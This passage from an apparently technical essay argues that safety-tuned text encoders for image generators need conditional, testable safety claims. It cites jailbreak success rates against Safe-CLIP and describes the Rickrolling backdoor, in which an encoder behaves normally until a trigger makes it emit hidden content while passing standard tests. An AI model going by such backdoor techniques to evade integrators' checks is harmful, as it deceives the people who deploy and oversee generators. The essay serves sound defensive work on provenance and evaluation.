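3. The inputs tested and the attacker assumed. With Safe-CLIP, 3.6% of the pictures from unsafe ViSU captions were unsafe, while published adversarial prompts succeeded 37.3% of the time.
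4. The layer and format of the features. LLaVA refused some harmful requests with features from its usual layer and answered them with features from another.
5. The generators tested, with versions and settings. Attacks on one AdvUnlearn encoder succeeded 16% of the time in one generator and 61% in another.
6. Other routes into the generator. Altered image prompts led to nudity despite safeguards that worked on text.
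7. The measured rate, with the classifier and the margin of error. For sexual prompts, SafeR-CLIP's rate was 1.4% with one classifier and 10.4% with two.
8. The cost to ordinary performance. A simplified version of AdvUnlearn looked very safe mainly because it ruined the pictures.
9. The changes that void the claim. Fine-tuning a generator on harmless, attractive pictures doubled its unsafe rate with the same Safe-CLIP encoder.

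In the language of contracts, the inputs, features, generators and routes are assumptions, and the measured rate takes the place of a guarantee.

### Hidden behaviour in the weights

An encoder's provenance matters because ordinary tests may not reveal tampering. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, altered CLIP's text encoder so that it behaves normally on ordinary prompts but produces the features of a different, hidden text when a prompt contains a chosen trigger. When they put this encoder into Stable Diffusion v1.4 and changed nothing else, prompts with the trigger usually produced images of what the hidden text described.

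The training closely resembles that of a safety-tuned encoder. One loss keeps the features of ordinary prompts near the original ones, as Safe-CLIP's preservation losses do. Another moves the features of prompts containing the trigger to a chosen target, much as redirection does for unsafe prompts. Pictures from ordinary prompts hardly changed, and the encoder's accuracy at classifying photographs fell only slightly. An integrator who measured the unsafe rate on I2P and the FID on COCO would probably notice nothing wrong, because the test prompts wouldn't contain the trigger.

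Struppek and colleagues also used their method to make an encoder ignore words associated with nudity, so the technique can serve either purpose. They advise users to check where their models come from. To help with this, a supplier can state who trained the encoder, which weights they started from, what data they used and where they published the result. The claim should also include a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. A matching hash shows that the integrator has the file the supplier tested, but it doesn't show that the file is free of hidden behaviour.

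A safety claim should also state the form in which the encoder is released. Poppi and colleagues trained Safe-CLIP by adding small matrices to CLIP's weights, and a developer can merge these matrices into the weights afterwards. If a supplier distributed them separately, an integrator who forgot to load them would be running the original CLIP without seeing an error message.

### A claim for Safe-CLIP in Stable Diffusion v1.4

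The table writes out a claim for Safe-CLIP's text encoder. *Blank* marks what the Safe-CLIP paper does not report.

| Part | Claim |
|---|---|
| Weights and provenance | The text encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14, which Poppi and colleagues fine-tuned on ViSU and released. Hash of the tested file: *blank*. |
| Property and harms | An unsafe caption gets features similar to those the original encoder gives its harmless counterpart, for twenty categories of harm. Unsafe rates for the twenty separately: *blank* (the paper groups them into seven). |
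| Inputs and attacker | Captions in the style of COCO, from ViSU, and 4,703 user prompts, from I2P. Users who search for prompts that defeat the encoder: *blank*. |
| Features | The generator receives the last layer's vectors at all 77 text positions. Similarity to the intended features at those positions: *blank*. |
| Generator and settings | Stable Diffusion v1.4, with five starting noises per prompt. Guidance scale and number of denoising steps: *blank*. |
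| Other routes | Text prompts only. Image prompts and edited pictures: *blank*. |
| Unsafe rate | NudeNet and Q16 together flag 3.6% of pictures from unsafe ViSU captions (26.2% with the original encoder) and 22.2% from I2P prompts (35.7% with the original). Margin of error, and the classifiers' own error rates on these pictures: *blank*. |
| Cost | For COCO captions, the FID rises from 14.7 to 15.7, and the CLIP similarity of picture and caption falls from 0.266 to 0.259. Harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, such as surgery: *blank*. |
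| Changes that void the claim | *Blank*. |

Ahn and Jung's attacks partly fill the blank on determined users, but they used Stable Diffusion v1.5 and looked only for sexual content.

An integrator can estimate the margin of error from the published figures. The test used five pictures for each of 4,703 prompts, or 23,515 pictures in total. If every picture were independent, the 95% margin around 22.2% would be about 0.5 points. But pictures from the same prompt tend to resemble each other. If all five always had the same result, there would be only 4,703 independent trials, and the margin would be about 1.2 points. The true margin is somewhere in between. The rate of 21.8% in a later test of Safe-CLIP is within it, while the 16.1% for the retrained version is far outside. For the 5,000 ViSU captions, the same calculation gives a margin of 0.2 to 0.5 points around 3.6%.

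These margins cover only chance variation. A larger uncertainty comes from how the researchers applied the classifiers. The paper reports two rates, both based on NudeNet and Q16, for Stable Diffusion v1.4 with its original encoder on unsafe ViSU captions. The rate is 26.2% in the main results and 43.8% in an appendix that compares two generators. Poppi and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they may have combined the classifiers differently or used different settings. A claim must therefore state the rule for combining the two classifiers' results, such as "unsafe if either flags the picture".

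A safety claim must define its categories as well as name them. Poppi and colleagues match I2P's self-harm category with only one of their twenty training categories, suicide. An integrator who reads "covers self-harm" might reasonably expect that coverage to include eating disorders or cutting, which the training categories don't name.

Figures for lost performance are useful mainly when compared with those of the alternatives. Safe Latent Diffusion at its strong setting had a lower unsafe rate on I2P than Safe-CLIP but raised the FID to 19.2. The loss also depends on the task. When Poppi and colleagues put Safe-CLIP's image encoder into LLaVA-1.5, the model's score for visual perception on the MME benchmark fell by 16%, while its accuracy on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, fell only from 35.1% to 33.1%.

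The supplier could fill in the final row without new experiments by stating that the claim lapses if anyone changes the encoder's weights, the denoiser's weights or the guidance scale, or adds another input or safeguard. Additional safeguards belong on the list because combining safeguards can raise the unsafe rate. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, adding Safe-CLIP to Safe Latent Diffusion's strong setting raised the rate on I2P, whose prompts come from real users, but lowered it on ViSU captions from 8.0% to 2.6%. A developer who retested only on ViSU would have missed the increase and approved the combination.

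### Car parts and modular safety cases

Carmakers already buy parts whose safety depends on the rest of the car. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of a car's electrical and electronic systems, lets a supplier develop a chip or a piece of software without a particular car in mind, as a *safety element out of context*. Part 10 of the standard defines the concept, according to the chip maker NXP.

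The supplier doesn't know which car its part will go into, so it has to make assumptions and write them down. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) lists the documents this produces. Assumptions of use cover things such as timing limits and safety mechanisms elsewhere in the vehicle. Assumptions of environment cover interfaces and communication protocols. A safety manual explains how to integrate, configure and test the part.

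The integrator then has to confirm the assumptions. Microchip, another chip maker, requires integrators to verify and meet every assumption of use. Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software* describes four steps for software: checking the assumptions against the target system, checking the element's specification against the system's requirements, verifying that the element runs correctly on the target, and testing it there as part of the complete product.

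Suppliers word their claims cautiously. Texas Instruments says one component "aids in achieving systematic integrity up to ASIL-B", the second lowest of the standard's four levels. The integrator must still show that the car is safe.

Electronic Design also describes a test suite that checks whether the software behaves identically after integration, an approach that would suit encoders almost unchanged. An encoder's supplier could publish a few hundred prompts with the exact features each should produce, and a tolerance for rounding differences between machines. The integrator would run the prompts through the finished system, save the features that reach the generator and compare them with the published ones. This would expose a wrong file, a wrong layer or a different way of padding prompts before anyone generated a picture.

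The comparison with cars does not extend to the generator. A chip supplier can assume that the car will cut power to a motor within 10 milliseconds, and an engineer can measure whether it does. An encoder's supplier would have to assume that the generator draws safe pictures from redirected features, and the integrator can only check that by generating pictures with the new encoder. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from tests of the complete system. Dividing the work can be difficult even for cars. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) analyses the problems that arise when development based on such assumptions involves a carmaker, its direct supplier and a chip maker.

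A modular safety case is one way to organise the evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In a modular one, engineers write a separate argument for each component and state what that component needs from the others. For an image generator, the encoder and generator premises of the assume-guarantee rule would each become a module, and a third module would contain the argument that nothing unsafe can enter by another route.

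Published results on safety-tuned encoders don't yet justify replacing one module and keeping the rest, which is the appeal of these encoders. The 22.2% for Safe-CLIP on I2P measures the encoder and Stable Diffusion v1.4 together, and nobody can divide it into a failure rate for each. If either one changes, the integrator has to measure the combination again.

### What EU law requires suppliers to disclose

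The European Union's AI Act imposes two main duties on some suppliers to inform the companies that build on their models. The duty for general-purpose models probably doesn't cover a stand-alone encoder like CLIP, and the other covers it only in certain systems.

The European Commission's *Article 53*, paragraph 1(b), requires providers of general-purpose AI models to give companies that intend to integrate a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal obligations. The Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum content, which includes the intended tasks, the types of system the model can go into, the architecture, the input and output formats, relevant software versions, the licence and information about the training data.

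The disclosures that Annex XII requires overlap with the parts of a safety claim about provenance and features. Annex XII does not require providers to report unsafe rates, an assumed attacker or a list of changes that void the results, although they may need to disclose some of these to explain the model's limitations.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives an indicative test under which a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. CLIP fails both parts. It outputs only features, and its training used about 10²² operations, by a rough calculation from its size and training data. It could still count if it is general enough. Language models such as Qwen2.5-VL, which serve as text encoders in newer generators, are more likely to count because they can generate text.

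Developers who only tune an encoder are even less likely to have this duty. According to the European Commission, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. FARE's training used about 0.2%. Article 53 also exempts models with public weights and a free and open-source licence from this duty, unless they pose systemic risks.

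The European Commission's *Article 25* has no size threshold but concerns only high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Paragraph 4 requires the provider of such a system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider will get. Since an amendment in July 2026, the paragraph has explicitly covered suppliers of an "AI model", which includes encoders. The paragraph exempts components that are publicly available under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose models. An openly licensed encoder that isn't a general-purpose model is therefore probably exempt.

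Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that the Act leaves the content of the agreement open. Schnurr argues that suppliers should provide at least the information the provider needs for compliance and can't reasonably obtain alone. For an encoder, that would include the training data and the features the losses constrain, since a provider can't work these out from the weights. The provider can measure the finished system's unsafe rate itself. Schnurr also recommends always stating which versions published information covers.

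However, Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers who contract directly with the provider concerning the high-risk system. If an encoder reaches the provider inside another company's captioning model, that company would have to get the information from the encoder's supplier and pass it on.

Article 25(2) comes closer to the nine-part claim. As amended, it requires disclosure of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But it applies when someone turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, so the duty falls on the provider of the original system, not on the supplier of an encoder inside it.

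The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The high-risk duties start later than planned. Those for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). Those for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery, start on 2 August 2028 (*Article 113*). Article 25 applies from the same two dates.

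For image generators, a new ban in the amending law, in effect since 2 December 2026, may matter more than either duty. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies the ban to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent. A provider may not offer a system made for this purpose, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the risk in the specific case, taking foreseeable misuse into account. A safer encoder could be one of these safeguards, but a retrieval score for the encoder alone would not demonstrate what the system generates.

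### Can a component be safe?

Some researchers would reject the idea of a safety claim for an encoder. *System safety engineering*, a 2014 essay, quotes the engineer Nancy Leveson's principle that safety is "a system property, not a component property". It explains that, on this view, accidents usually result from unintended interactions among components rather than the failure of a single one.

For example, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, reused software from the earlier Therac-20. Errors in that software had done no harm in the Therac-20, because separate hardware blocked dangerous doses. The Therac-25 lacked that hardware and gave several patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal.

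Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar argument to AI. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. One of their reasons is that a model often lacks the information that would show whether a use is harmful. Under the new EU ban, for example, whether an intimate picture of a real person is lawful can depend on that person's consent. The same prompt could come from someone with or without that consent, so an encoder that receives only the prompt can't tell which is the case.

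Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its use, so blanket rules against either are unhelpful. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) include both in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, distinguishing "upstream" safety, which concerns a model apart from any particular application, from "downstream" safety, which concerns the model in its context of use.

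A conditional safety claim is compatible with Leveson's principle. "This encoder is safe" leaves out the system, but "this encoder's features meet condition A" can be true whatever system uses the encoder, and so can "if the generator meets condition B, the pictures will be safe". The Therac case supports such claims. If the software's documentation had stated that safe operation depended on separate hardware protection, the statement would have been true and would have warned engineers not to remove that protection.

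Some conditional claims are true but useless. For example, "With this encoder, any generator that never produces unsafe images will be safe" is true of every encoder. A condition helps only if an integrator can check it without already knowing whether the whole system is safe. Integrators can check the file's hash, the layer and the format of the features this way, which can rule out a bad combination within minutes. No one has yet found a comparable condition for the generator. Until someone does, the most informative part of an encoder's claim will be the rates measured in named generators, and an integrator with a different generator will have to measure them again.
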